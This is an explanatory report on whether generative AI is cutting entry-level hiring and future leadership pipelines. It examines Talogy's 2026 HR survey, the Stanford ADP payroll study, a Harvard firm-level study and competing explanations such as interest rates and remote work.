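# AI, Entry-Level Jobs and the Supply of Future Leaders: The September 2026 Talogy Report and the Evidence Around It

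## What the September 2026 report asked and found

Employers have long used entry-level jobs both to get routine work done, such as first drafts, data checks and standard reports, and to give junior staff experience that some of them will later need as managers and executives. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code and analysis on request, can now do much of this work. Economists and employers disagree about whether it is reducing the number of junior jobs, and whether organisations that hire fewer juniors now will run short of experienced people in ten or twenty years.

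In September 2026 Talogy, a firm that sells employers assessments and programmes for choosing and developing staff, published survey results on the leadership half of that question. It issued a press release on 17 September, *78% of HR and talent leaders warn AI poses a threat* (Talogy, 2026). The next day the trade publication Human Resources Director covered the survey in *AI is squeezing entry-level jobs, and future leaders with them* (Wilson, 2026). The article reported that 78% of respondents worried about losing critical leadership skills over the long term, because AI is taking over the tasks junior staff used to learn from.

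The claim broadened between the survey and the headline. Respondents expressed concern about skills. Talogy's title presented this as a threat to leadership pipelines, meaning the succession of people inside an organisation who are gaining the experience needed for senior posts. Wilson's headline added a claim about jobs, which the article bases on a different source, the accounting firm PwC's 2026 AI Jobs Barometer.

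### The survey and its figures

Talogy surveyed 207 people working in the United States and the United Kingdom: senior human resources (HR) leaders, recruitment managers, and learning and development specialists. Talogy's *The AI capability gap* (2026), published on 20 August, reported results from a survey of the same size and the same three groups, and the September figure almost certainly comes from that survey. The August release mentions seven sectors but lists only six: manufacturing, retail and commerce, financial services, healthcare, technology, and government.

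The August coverage did not discuss leadership. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported on 26 August that employers were struggling to measure how well their staff work with AI, and Gillian Manning reported much the same in the magazine HRO Today. Both gave a figure of 78%, but for questions that were not about leadership. Three different answers in Talogy's published results share that percentage, so "78%" is ambiguous on its own. Most of the figures below come from Talogy's *The AI assessment gap*, a short summary of the survey.

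| What respondents told Talogy | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned about a long-term loss of critical leadership skills | 78% | Wilson |
| They have difficulty assessing AI-related skills | 78% | Talogy, survey summary |
| Future assessments must go beyond technical skill with AI tools | 78% | Talogy, August release |
| AI is moderately or significantly reducing entry-level work | 93% | Talogy, survey summary |
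| AI-driven role changes will (43%) or might (40%) create gaps in the leadership pipeline | 83% | Talogy, survey summary |
| AI is automating work at least moderately | 95% | Talogy, survey summary |
| They feel "very prepared" to adapt job descriptions and career paths for AI | 38% | Talogy, survey summary |

The 78% figure on leadership skills appears in neither the summary nor the August release. The closest question in the summary is about gaps in the leadership pipeline, where the 83% figure combines people whoVexpected role changes to create a gap with people who thought they might. Only 43% expected a gap, and the others could still regard one as unlikely.

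The 93% figure for entry-level work has a similar problem, since Talogy did not publish the split between "moderately" and "significantly". Nearly everyone (99%) had seen AI change how their organisation designs roles, but only about a third called the change major, so many of the 93% probably had something fairly modest in mind. They saw the largest effects in analytics and reporting (69%) and in administrative and operational work (53%), where juniors have often started out.

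Talogy also asked which capabilities matter most in a workplace with AI. Respondents chose proficiency with AI tools most often (48%), followed by data literacy (43%), adaptability (42%), problem solving (40%), and judgement and critical thinking (36%). They could evidently pick several, since the shares add up to more than 100%. A manager can want AI-literate recruits this year and still fear a shortage of good judgement in fifteen years, so this result does not contradict the worry about leadership. But it suggests that the skills at the centre of the September message were not respondents' main concern when they thought about present needs.

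Thirty-eight percent of respondents felt "very prepared" to rewrite job descriptions and career paths, and 63% rated their efforts to train staff in AI "somewhat effective" rather than "very effective". Most respondents saw at least a possible gap in the pipeline, and most were also not fully confident that they could redesign the jobs that feed it. These are probably the survey questions respondents were best placed to answer, since they concern their own departments.

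### How much weight the answers can bear

Neither the summary nor the August release reports how Talogy found its 207 respondents, how many people declined to take part, when the survey ran, or the exact wording of the questions. Each of these could affect the results. If the sample came from Talogy's own clients and contacts, it would over-represent organisations that already spend money on leadership development. A question that describes AI taking over training tasks before asking how concerned the respondent is will also draw more concern than an open question about the main risks of AI.

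How respondents were chosen matters more than sampling error, because nothing Talogy has published shows that the selection was random. In a simple random sample of 207 people, a result of 78% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so a clear majority would remain. The summary also presents many results as percentages "of organizations", although the survey questioned individuals, and it doesn't indicate whether several of them worked for the same employer. It gives no separate results for the two countries or for large and small firms. Because there was only one round of answers, the survey can't show whether the worry is growing.

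The survey can reasonably show that concern about leadership skills was common among the HR and talent specialists who answered. Their opinion deserves some attention because they design junior roles and run promotion schemes, and may notice a change in what new recruits learn well before it appears in any statistics. They are less able to forecast the supply of executives in the 2040s, and nobody can yet check the expectation Talogy recorded on this point.

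Opinion surveys of this sort can also point in opposite directions. Hale (2026), in *9 in 10 HR leaders believe AI will create new entry-level roles*, reported that 94% of HR leaders in another survey expected AI to create new junior roles. One can believe both that AI is reducing existing junior work and that it will create new junior jobs, so neither survey should be read as a measure of hiring.

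In comments published by eTrade for all, Hannah Calhoon, vice-president of AI at the job site Indeed, said that junior-level postings on the site fell 7% in 2025 while senior-level postings rose 4%. Calhoon shares Talogy's worry and called the gap a warning sign, but her figures are a different kind of evidence because they measure what employers advertised rather than how they felt. They do not count hires or establish that AI caused the difference.

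Talogy sells leadership development, so it has a commercial interest in finding that employers fear for their future leaders. Its *News & Press Releases* page lists launches of products for early-career staff and for assessing leaders, and in May 2026 it launched a product for identifying and developing "high potential" employees (Talogy, 2026). The survey summary ends with an advertisement for the firm's Human-AI Collaboration Model, which Talogy says maps how well a person works with AI and whether using it strengthens or erodes their skills over time. The subtitle of its September press release promotes a new guide to "intentional development". This commercial interest is relevant to which questions Talogy chose to ask and which answers it chose to publicise, but it does not make the percentages wrong.

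The September announcement also proposed a remedy, a model called RISE, which groups the skills that Talogy thinks organizations need to protect: responsiveness (being open to adapting), insight (thinking critically), sustainability (staying resilient through change) and effectiveness (turning ideas into results by working with others). According to Wilson, the model draws on research involving more than 6,000 employees, managers and talent professionals worldwide. The 78% figure is still based on only 207 people. Wilson's article does not explain how Talogy derived the four categories from the larger body of research, or whether people who score well on them go on to lead better. In the same article, Ali Shalfrooshan, Talogy's director of science strategy, argued that leadership development should begin at the early-career stage. This may well be good advice, but the survey did not test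 it.

### Entry-level work and entry-level hiring

The 93% figure concerns entry-level *work*, meaning the tasks that juniors do, though it is the figure readers could most easily mistake for evidence about jobs. Entry-level *hiring* is the number of people employers take on to do those tasks, and one can change without the other. A bank might have an AI system write the first draft of every credit report and still recruit its usual forty graduates, who would now check drafts and visit clients, or it might recruit only twenty. Talogy's published results don't include the number of juniors respondents hired, this year or any other, so they cannot distinguish between these two cases. *How AI is taking over jobs*, a post on Talogy's blog, describes a tough market for graduates, apprentices and interns and remarks that some people already declare entry-level roles "dead", but this is commentary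 on the market, not a survey result.

An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no work experience in the field. Researchers rarely observe this directly, so they identify junior workers and jobs by the worker's age, the job title, or the experience an advertisement asks for. These methods pick out overlapping but different groups. For example, counting by age includes a 24-year-old in her third year as a programmer and leaves out a 40-year-old who has just changed career, though their job titles might suggest the opposite.

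Researchers who want to link hiring to AI also need to identify the jobs it could affect, and most use an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with. PwC's *A framework for safeguarding and reinventing early career pathways*, for example, sorts entry-level occupations into four groups by exposure and finds about 2.2 times as much net change in required skills in the most exposed group as in the least exposed. A high score does not show that anyone in the occupation is using AI. Nor does it show that AI will replace workers, because the score includes tasks that a junior might do faster with AI's help.

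### Two claims in one headline

"AI is squeezing entry-level jobs, and future leaders with them" contains a claim about the present, that employers are hiring fewer juniors because of AI, and a prediction that they will later lack leaders. The headline makes the second sound like a consequence of the first. A rough piece of accounting shows why it need not be. For a firm that promotes from within:

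people ready to lead = juniors hired × share who stay × share of those who learn enough

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm hires 100 juniors in a year, 20 of them are still there fifteen years later, and half of those 20 have learned enough for a senior post, which gives the firm ten candidates. It would have only seven if it hired 70 juniors and nothing else changed, or if it still hired 100 but the share of remaining juniors who had learned enough fell from 50% to 35%. The jobs half of Wilson's headline concerns the number hired, while the worry that 78% of Talogy's respondents expressed is mostly about what juniors learn after they are hired.

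So a leadership gap could open even if hiring does not fall. In a discussion reported in Human Resources Director's *Entry-level roles and AI* (2026), senior HR leaders noted that junior staff who lean on AI tools are missing the judgement that experience builds. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* also warns that juniors may become more productive without working through the problems, odd cases and tool failures that develop deeper judgement. It lists this as a separate risk from a smaller pipeline.

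Such juniors would mainly miss out on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words, unlike codified knowledge, which they can write down and teach from text. An accountant can learn the rules for recognising revenue from a text, but usually has to go through many sets of figures to sense that a client's look too smooth and that somebody should ring the warehouse. *How to build judgment when AI does the work* (2026), from the Swiss business school IMD, uses the term "judgment gap" for what happens when early-career workers lose the chance to build this kind of knowledge on the job. The Talogy survey did not examine whether routine tasks are the only way to build it, or merely the way employers happened to use because the tasks needed doing anyway.

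Hiring could also fall without causing a shortage of leaders. In the example above, a firm with six senior posts to fill would still have enough people after either change. A firm with eight posts would be one short, but it could recruit from outside, keep more of its juniors by paying them better, or train the smaller intake more carefully so that a larger share became ready. It might also need fewer managers by then. Outside recruitment is limited because it helps one firm at the expense of another, and it cannot help if every employer has cut back at the same time. PwC's framework sensibly separates the question of how people get into work from that of how organisations continue to produce managers.

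### Four views of the problem

Four views recur in the wider debate, and it is possible to hold more than one of them.

- AI is already cutting entry-level hiring, a view for which the World Economic Forum (2026), in an article of June, cited Harvard research on junior employment as a signal from the market.
- Other forces, such as a general slowdown in recruitment, explain most of the fall, and some sceptics doubt the talk of crisis altogether, among them Charlie Ball, a British labour-market specialist whose piece for the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) carries the title "The graduate jobs market isn't collapsing".
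- Employers are redesigning junior jobs and not removing them, along the lines that the World Economic Forum (2026) set out in an article of March, with newcomers monitoring workflows, spotting breakdowns and checking the quality of what AI produces.
- Fewer junior jobs today will mean fewer leaders later, and the World Economic Forum warned in June that organisations which do nothing about it will hit a "leadership wall" within five years.

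## The view that AI is already cutting entry-level hiring

People who hold this view usually argue that new graduates bring mostly codified knowledge to a job, and that language models learned from much the same textbooks and written procedures. Experienced colleagues also have tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down, so models have little to learn it from. If AI supplies codified knowledge easily but tacit knowledge badly, it competes with new graduates and mostly helps their experienced colleagues.

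An employer who needs less junior work can dismiss juniors or stop replacing those who leave. Dismissals can bring severance pay, legal trouble and bad feeling, and they waste what the firm spent on training. Leaving a vacancy unfilled costs far less, and hardly anyone notices. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggested in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that firms may therefore shrink their junior intake before they let anyone go. They added that firms already have little incentive to train beginners, who may take their new skills elsewhere. If this is right, the first sign of AI in the labour market would be a lack of openings for people in their early twenties, with few redundancies.

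### How AI can help juniors and still reduce demand for them

Experiments seem to be evidence against this view. When researchers give workers an AI assistant and a fixed task, the least experienced usually gain the most. In one study of customer support, productivity rose by about 14% on average and by more among novices. Firms might therefore want more juniors, since each can do more.

Two Harvard researchers, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, built a model that reconciles the two. A firm's work consists of tasks ranked by complexity. Juniors do the simpler ones and seniors the harder ones, with the boundary at the point where either would cost the firm the same. AI then takes over the simplest tasks completely and makes people faster at the rest, juniors especially. Demand for junior labour changes by the sum of three terms:

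change in junior labour = − labour on tasks that AI takes over + change in labour on tasks that juniors keep + labour on tasks that juniors take over from seniors

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's juniors work a total of 100 hours a week. AI takes over tasks that used 30 of those hours. Juniors become 25% more productive at the remaining work, so it takes 56 hours instead of 70. They can also handle some work that seniors used to do, which adds 10 hours. The firm now needs 66 hours of junior labour instead of 100, even though each junior is more productive. An experiment that gives everyone the same task measures only the 25% productivity gain.

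The fall from 70 hours to 56 depends on the firm needing its tasks in fairly fixed proportions. A law firm whose juniors check contracts faster does not need many more contracts checked unless it also wins more deals. In the model, this means an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 1 or less. If tasks replace one another more easily, the firm may shift towards the work that juniors now do cheaply, and could want more of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger also hold the firm's total output fixed, which leaves out the possibility that lower costs bring in more business and therefore more junior jobs.

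### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study revised in August 2026, uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at US firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

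A sample this large is useful because any one occupation has few young workers. In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 each month. The Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, reached only about 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages.

ADP matches each job title to a standard occupation, and the researchers rank the occupations by AI exposure. Their main ranking uses scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 rated whether a language model, alone or with extra software built around it, could at least halve the time a work task takes without loss of quality. An occupation's score combines the ratings of its tasks. The researchers divide the ranked occupations into five groups, or quintiles. Software developers and customer service representatives rank high, and home health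 aides rank near the bottom.

The main comparison needs no statistical model. It takes workers aged 22 to 25 and sets employment growth in the two most exposed groups of occupations against growth in the other three, starting from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as six facts:

1. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
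2. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less-exposed occupations. It fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.
3. The gap has widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
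4. Reduced hiring accounts for the gap, and increased separations do not. The researchers count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages. Among the young, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce, while a gap opened up in hiring.
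5. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI as a substitute for their own work. Where AI use mainly complements workers, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff.
6. Employers have adjusted the number of people they employ more than what they pay them. Trends in base pay differ little by age or exposure, although base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed jobs.

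For the fifth fact, the researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the AI model Claude by work task. It also records whether users handed the task over to the model or worked through it with the model. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point above age 40. Where working through tasks with the model was more common, growth was about 2 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49, but there was no clear link with growth among young workers.

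A separate comparison, between only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, also breaks the results down by age.

| Age group | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed fifth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 percentage points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 |

These figures come from firms that ADP has followed since 2018, and only the one for the youngest group is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the sample that starts in 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 fell behind by 7 points, a clearer gap, so the problem may extend past age 25.

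For supporters of this view, the age pattern is probably the most persuasive part of the study. Accountants and programmers in their forties did not lose out in these data, as one would expect them to if firms simply wanted less accounting or software. The pattern also fits the idea about codified and tacit knowledge, which the researchers tested more directly by having a language model read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score how far each job relies on each kind. Early-career employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster where tacit knowledge matters more.

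Some geographical evidence also supports this view. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the US states where workers use Claude most relative to the size of the labour force, and it fell least in the states with the least use. The declines were also steeper for young women than for young men, which is consistent with women being more concentrated in the exposed occupations that are shrinking.

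Employment trends for young workers differ by occupation. By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. AI can do little of the physical and personal work of home health aides. In the October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the study's main results every month, employment grew more for early-career aides than for those in other age groups.

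Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as patterns, not as an estimate of what AI has caused. The gap shrinks when they account for how many graduates each occupation employs.

### What the 19% gap measures

It is easy to read the 19% as the share of young workers' jobs that have gone. An invented example shows the difference. Two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people at the start. Three and a half years later the less-exposed group employs 110 and the exposed group employs 89. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would also employ 110, so the gap is:

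1 − 89/110 = 0.19, or 19%

Employment in the exposed group has fallen by 11%, and the rest of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less-exposed group. A 19% gap could appear even without a fall, if employment in the exposed group stayed at 100 while the less-exposed group grew to about 123.

The relative figure is still useful to a young person looking for work, because it compares exposed occupations with a plausible alternative. But it can't be used to calculate how many jobs were lost to AI. If some 23-year-olds who would have become programmers took jobs in less-exposed occupations instead, they lowered the 89 for exposed occupations and raised the 110 for less-exposed ones, so the gap counts them twice.

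The effect on young people's employment as a whole is much smaller. The two most exposed groups held about 57% of the sample's jobs for 22-to-25-year-olds in November 2022, so an 11% fall in those groups cut the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in the other occupations offset most of that, and the total ended about 2% lower. Employment in every older age group grew over the same period, by as much as 11% for those aged 35 to 40. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, an update from ADP's research arm, reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was still contracting in July 2026, by 1.3%.

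The first version of the study, in August 2025, gave a relative decline of 13%, and the November 2025 version gave 16%. These estimates can't be read as a trend with the current 19%, because they measure something different. Both came from regressions that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. The 19% comes from comparing totals without that adjustment.

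The researchers recalculated the older data using the current measure and got 15% for July 2025, the last month covered by the August 2025 version, so the like-for-like increase is four points in eleven months. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs has shrunk since the researchers improved their data processing, so the earlier figures of 13% and 16% are best treated as superseded.

### Firms that adopt AI

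The Stanford researchers could not check which firms actually use AI, because an exposure score describes what AI could do in an occupation and ADP anonymises the firms in its data. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the question at the level of the firm. The May 2026 version of their paper uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements collected by the data company Revelio Labs, covering about 281,000 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. Revelio assigns every position to one of seven levels of seniority, and Hosseini and Lichtinger count workers in the bottom two as junior, whatever their age.

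To find firms that had adopted generative AI, they searched nearly 199 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". About 603,000 matched, but many only mentioned AI in passing, so they had a language model pick out the advertisements for what they call GenAI integrators, workers who would build the technology into the firm's work. That left about 132,000 advertisements, and any firm that had posted at least one counts as an adopter.

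By this test, 10,433 firms had adopted generative AI by March 2025. They make up less than 4% of the firms but 16% of the employment, because they average 546 employees, against 108 at other firms. The method misses firms where staff use ChatGPT without any formal project. Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that this probably makes their estimates too small, since some firms that use AI are counted in the comparison group.

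Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing faster than elsewhere, as it had for years. The researchers call this pattern "seniority-biased", by analogy with the older idea that computers favoured educated workers over less educated ones.

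They also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hit the whole firm, and again found that junior employment fell by roughly 9% relative to senior employment. Junior employment started to drop about two quarters after a firm's first integrator advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters. Within adopting firms, junior employment in highly exposed occupations, where AI can do more of the work, fell by roughly 7% relative to junior employment in less-exposed ones.

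The fall came mainly from slower hiring, as in the payroll data. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave, relative to those elsewhere, so the firms were not pushing them out. Promotions could also reduce the number of juniors, but the promotion rate rose by only 0.03 percentage points a quarter.

Job advertisements give some evidence of the mechanism. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,000 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of work tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopting firms' advertisements for junior posts, but not in those for senior posts. The junior result is only marginally significant on its own, though the contrast with senior posts is somewhat firmer. They found no sign that tasks once typical of senior posts were moving into junior ones. Without such a shift, juniors in the invented example above would not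 gain 10 hours of work from seniors, and the firm would want only 56 hours of junior labour.

The timing is a slight problem for this view, because junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT came out, and firms rarely reorganise their work that quickly. Hosseini and Lichtinger's explanation is that employers acted on what they expected AI to do. A firm that expects to need fewer juniors in two years, and would rather not dismiss any, has a reason to stop recruiting now. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors roughly tripled between the end of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, which fits this explanation, but the researchers could not test it directly. If they are right, and employers overestimated what AI would soon be able to do, some of the lost hiring could come back.

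### The "80% per quarter" figure

In June 2026 the World Economic Forum published *The AI-related leadership crisis that's only five years away*, an article on the "leadership wall" by Cortez, chief people officer at the software company Cornerstone OnDemand. It cites Harvard research for a 9% fall in junior employment at organisations adopting generative AI, with entry-level hiring "dipping 80% per quarter since 2023". The hiring figure is wrong as stated. The 9% matches Hosseini and Lichtinger's result, but the article omits that the fall is relative to non-adopters.

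Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that adopting firms hired on average 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter after the start of 2023, relative to other firms. They describe this as a reduction of about 80% from an earlier average of 5.06 junior hires per firm per quarter. They count hires per quarter, but the 80% is a single average difference for the whole period. It does not mean that hiring fell by 80% every quarter, which would take a firm from 100 junior hires in one quarter to 20 in the next, 4 in the one after that and then practically none.

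Even a one-off reduction of 80% looks far too high for adopters. The average of 5.06 appears to cover all the firms in the study, most of which are small non-adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger also report that adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, about half of them junior. If adopters made roughly 15 junior hires a quarter, 4 fewer would be a reduction of about 27%. This estimate is rough because the averages run from 2015 to 2025 and so include the period after the fall, but the true base for adopters is almost certainly well above 5.

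The 9% fall in junior employment is a useful check on the hiring figures. An average adopter had around 226 junior employees. With 4.0 fewer junior hires and 1.1 fewer junior departures each quarter, it would lose about 17 of them over six quarters, or 8%, which is close to the reported 9%. If adopters had cut junior hiring by 80%, from 15 a quarter to 3, their junior workforce would have shrunk by nearly 30% over the same period. A fairer summary of the paper is that adopters hired roughly a quarter fewer juniors than they otherwise would have, which is still a large change for anyone applying to these firms.

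### Who holds this view

Some recruiters hold this view because of what their clients ask for. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal quoted an executive at the recruitment firm Hirewell who said that marketing agencies had almost stopped requesting entry-level staff. Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, was more cautious that September, telling reporters that AI was having some effect, particularly on young people coming out of college, but that it was hard to say how big it was. The Stanford researchers are also cautious, concluding only that their results are consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level employment.

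In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made the best-known forecast, that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by May 2030. Neither study has measured a decline on that scale. The payroll data show an 11% fall over three and a half years, and only among 22-to-25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations, so job losses would have to speed up a great deal for Amodei to be right. They could speed up, because AI is improving quickly and the pace up to 2030 does not have to match the average since 2022.

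## The view that other forces explain most of the fall

Few economists dispute that American graduates are finding it harder to start careers. The New York Fed (2026) put unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019. Those who doubt that AI caused much of this usually point first to the timing. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming said that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that remote work seemed a likelier cause.

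Other economists blame higher interest rates, over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic, or a general reluctance among employers to hire or dismiss workers. Several of these explanations could be partly right, but each has to account for why the youngest workers suffered most.

### Higher interest rates

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). When borrowing costs more, firms delay expansion, and entry-level hiring is one of the easiest things to delay. Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argued in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the rise in interest rates is the most plausible explanation for the Stanford payroll findings.

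Their main evidence is 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, which they sorted by the same AI exposure scores that the Stanford study used. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began to raise rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Employment would fall later, because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

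Higher interest rates would hit AI-exposed occupations hardest because those jobs are concentrated in sectors that Iscenko and Curto Millet regard as the most sensitive to the cost of capital and to uncertainty. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more than those for other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

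They also doubt that firms could have replaced workers with AI so quickly. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting firms build ChatGPT's model into their own software that March, and it didn't launch a version with corporate data protection until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms told the US Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

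The Census figure probably understates adoption, since the question left out AI that staff used for other purposes. The argument about speed is also weaker if employers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford study, replied in *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that construction and other work highly sensitive to interest rates has the lowest AI exposure.

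Google's economists work for a company that sells AI and benefits if the public blames the Fed. But the advertisements come from Lightcast, a data firm whose records other economists also use, so they can check the date of the peak. Researchers writing in ProMarket used a similar gap in Sweden, where rates began to rise in April 2022, and found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall in advertisements there.

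### Why the youngest group shrinks first

Iscenko and Curto Millet add an argument about cohorts that would apply whatever caused the slowdown. Every year some workers in the 22-to-25 age group turn 26 and leave it, so the group keeps its size only if employers hire young workers to replace them. Older groups also lose members as they age, but they gain others as younger workers age into them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an occupation employs 100 people at every age from 22 upwards. Each year 100 new graduates join at 22. At every other age, 10 people leave and employers hire 10 replacements. Employers then halve their hiring at every age for a year but dismiss no one.

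| Age group | Before | After a year of half the usual hiring | The same, if only half as many people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 335 (−16%) | 350 (−13%) |
| 26–35 | 1,000 | 950 (−5%) | 1,000 (no change) |

The last column is probably the more realistic, because people tend to stay in their jobs when there are few others to move to. Employers cut hiring by the same proportion at every age, but the result looks as though something has singled out the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet use a more extreme case in which all hiring stops for a year and nobody leaves. The youngest group shrinks by 25% and every other group stays the same size.

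This is a good reason not to treat the age pattern alone as proof that AI replaces beginners. But it doesn't identify what slowed hiring, and the same arithmetic would apply if AI had led employers to cut recruitment at every age. It also can't explain why young people fell behind in exposed occupations in particular, unless hiring slowed more there. Iscenko and Curto Millet say it did, and attribute the larger slowdown to interest rates.

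The effect also levels off. If hiring in the example stayed at half its old level and departures matched replacements, the youngest group would fall to 200 after four years and then stop shrinking, while the smaller intakes would begin to reduce the number of people aged 26 and over. A single drop in hiring in spring 2022 would therefore have had most of its effect on the 22-to-25 group by spring 2026. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured was still widening in June 2026, so the cohort argument requires hiring to have kept falling.

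Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that the junior ones had levelled off sooner. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior advertisements would probably have fallen further than senior ones. But their data end in August 2025, and on the job site Indeed, junior advertisements fell over 2025 as a whole while senior ones rose.

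### Over-hiring in technology

Technology firms recruited heavily during the pandemic, when people worked, shopped and entertained themselves online. Once demand settled, some had more staff than they needed. The cheapest way to correct this was to stop recruiting, which hurt new graduates most because they had no job to hold on to. Young programmers would be especially vulnerable, since so many of their potential employers were cutting back at once.

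Over-hiring was among the theories economists had been debating before the Stanford study appeared, according to the American Enterprise Institute's post *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025). *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, also treats it as one of the forces that may have been at work around 2022. The brief notes that companies increasingly attribute layoffs to AI, but that some recent layoffs seem intended to undo pandemic hiring or free up cash for AI investment.

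Neither source estimates how much over-hiring contributed to the fall in junior hiring, and this explanation has less evidence behind it than the argument about interest rates. The effect of over-hiring should also fade with time, because a firm that recruited too many people in 2021 will have lost many of them through ordinary departures by 2026 and would then need to recruit again unless something else had changed. Over-hiring also does not easily explain weakness outside technology. Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg that the pattern in the payroll data remains when he excludes the whole technology sector.

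### Remote work

The Irish Times (2026) explained in an article on the remote-work theory that beginners need more supervision than experienced recruits and learn a good deal by watching the people around them. A trainee at home can't overhear how a colleague handles an angry client, and a manager is less likely to notice that the trainee is stuck. Experienced staff can manage without much of this support, so an employer with a remote team has a reason to pay more for someone who already knows the job.

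In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a New York Fed post, Emanuel (2026) and coauthors Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais estimated how much this has mattered. They used an index of how easily an occupation's tasks can be done remotely, which classes software engineering as "remotable" but not mechanical engineering. They then compared the unemployment of younger and older graduates in each kind of work.

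Unemployment among young graduates in remotable occupations rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among older workers in the same occupations. In non-remotable occupations, the gap between young and old widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal. The researchers calculated from these comparisons that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. When they held AI exposure constant, differences between younger and older workers persisted in both kinds of job.

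Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose only slightly, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, so remote work's estimated 64% share would account for roughly 0.4 percentage points. That share doesn't necessarily apply to the two-point rise between March 2019 and March 2026, which covers a narrower age group and compares two single months, the second of which falls after the period used for the estimate.

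They also studied one large company. Its staff, especially younger workers, received much less feedback when they sat even a short distance from their colleagues. While its offices were closed, the company hired fewer inexperienced people and more experienced ones. It went back to hiring younger workers when the offices reopened, except on teams whose members worked in different places. One company may not be typical, but interest rates and the state of the economy would have affected both kinds of team, so they probably don't explain the difference.

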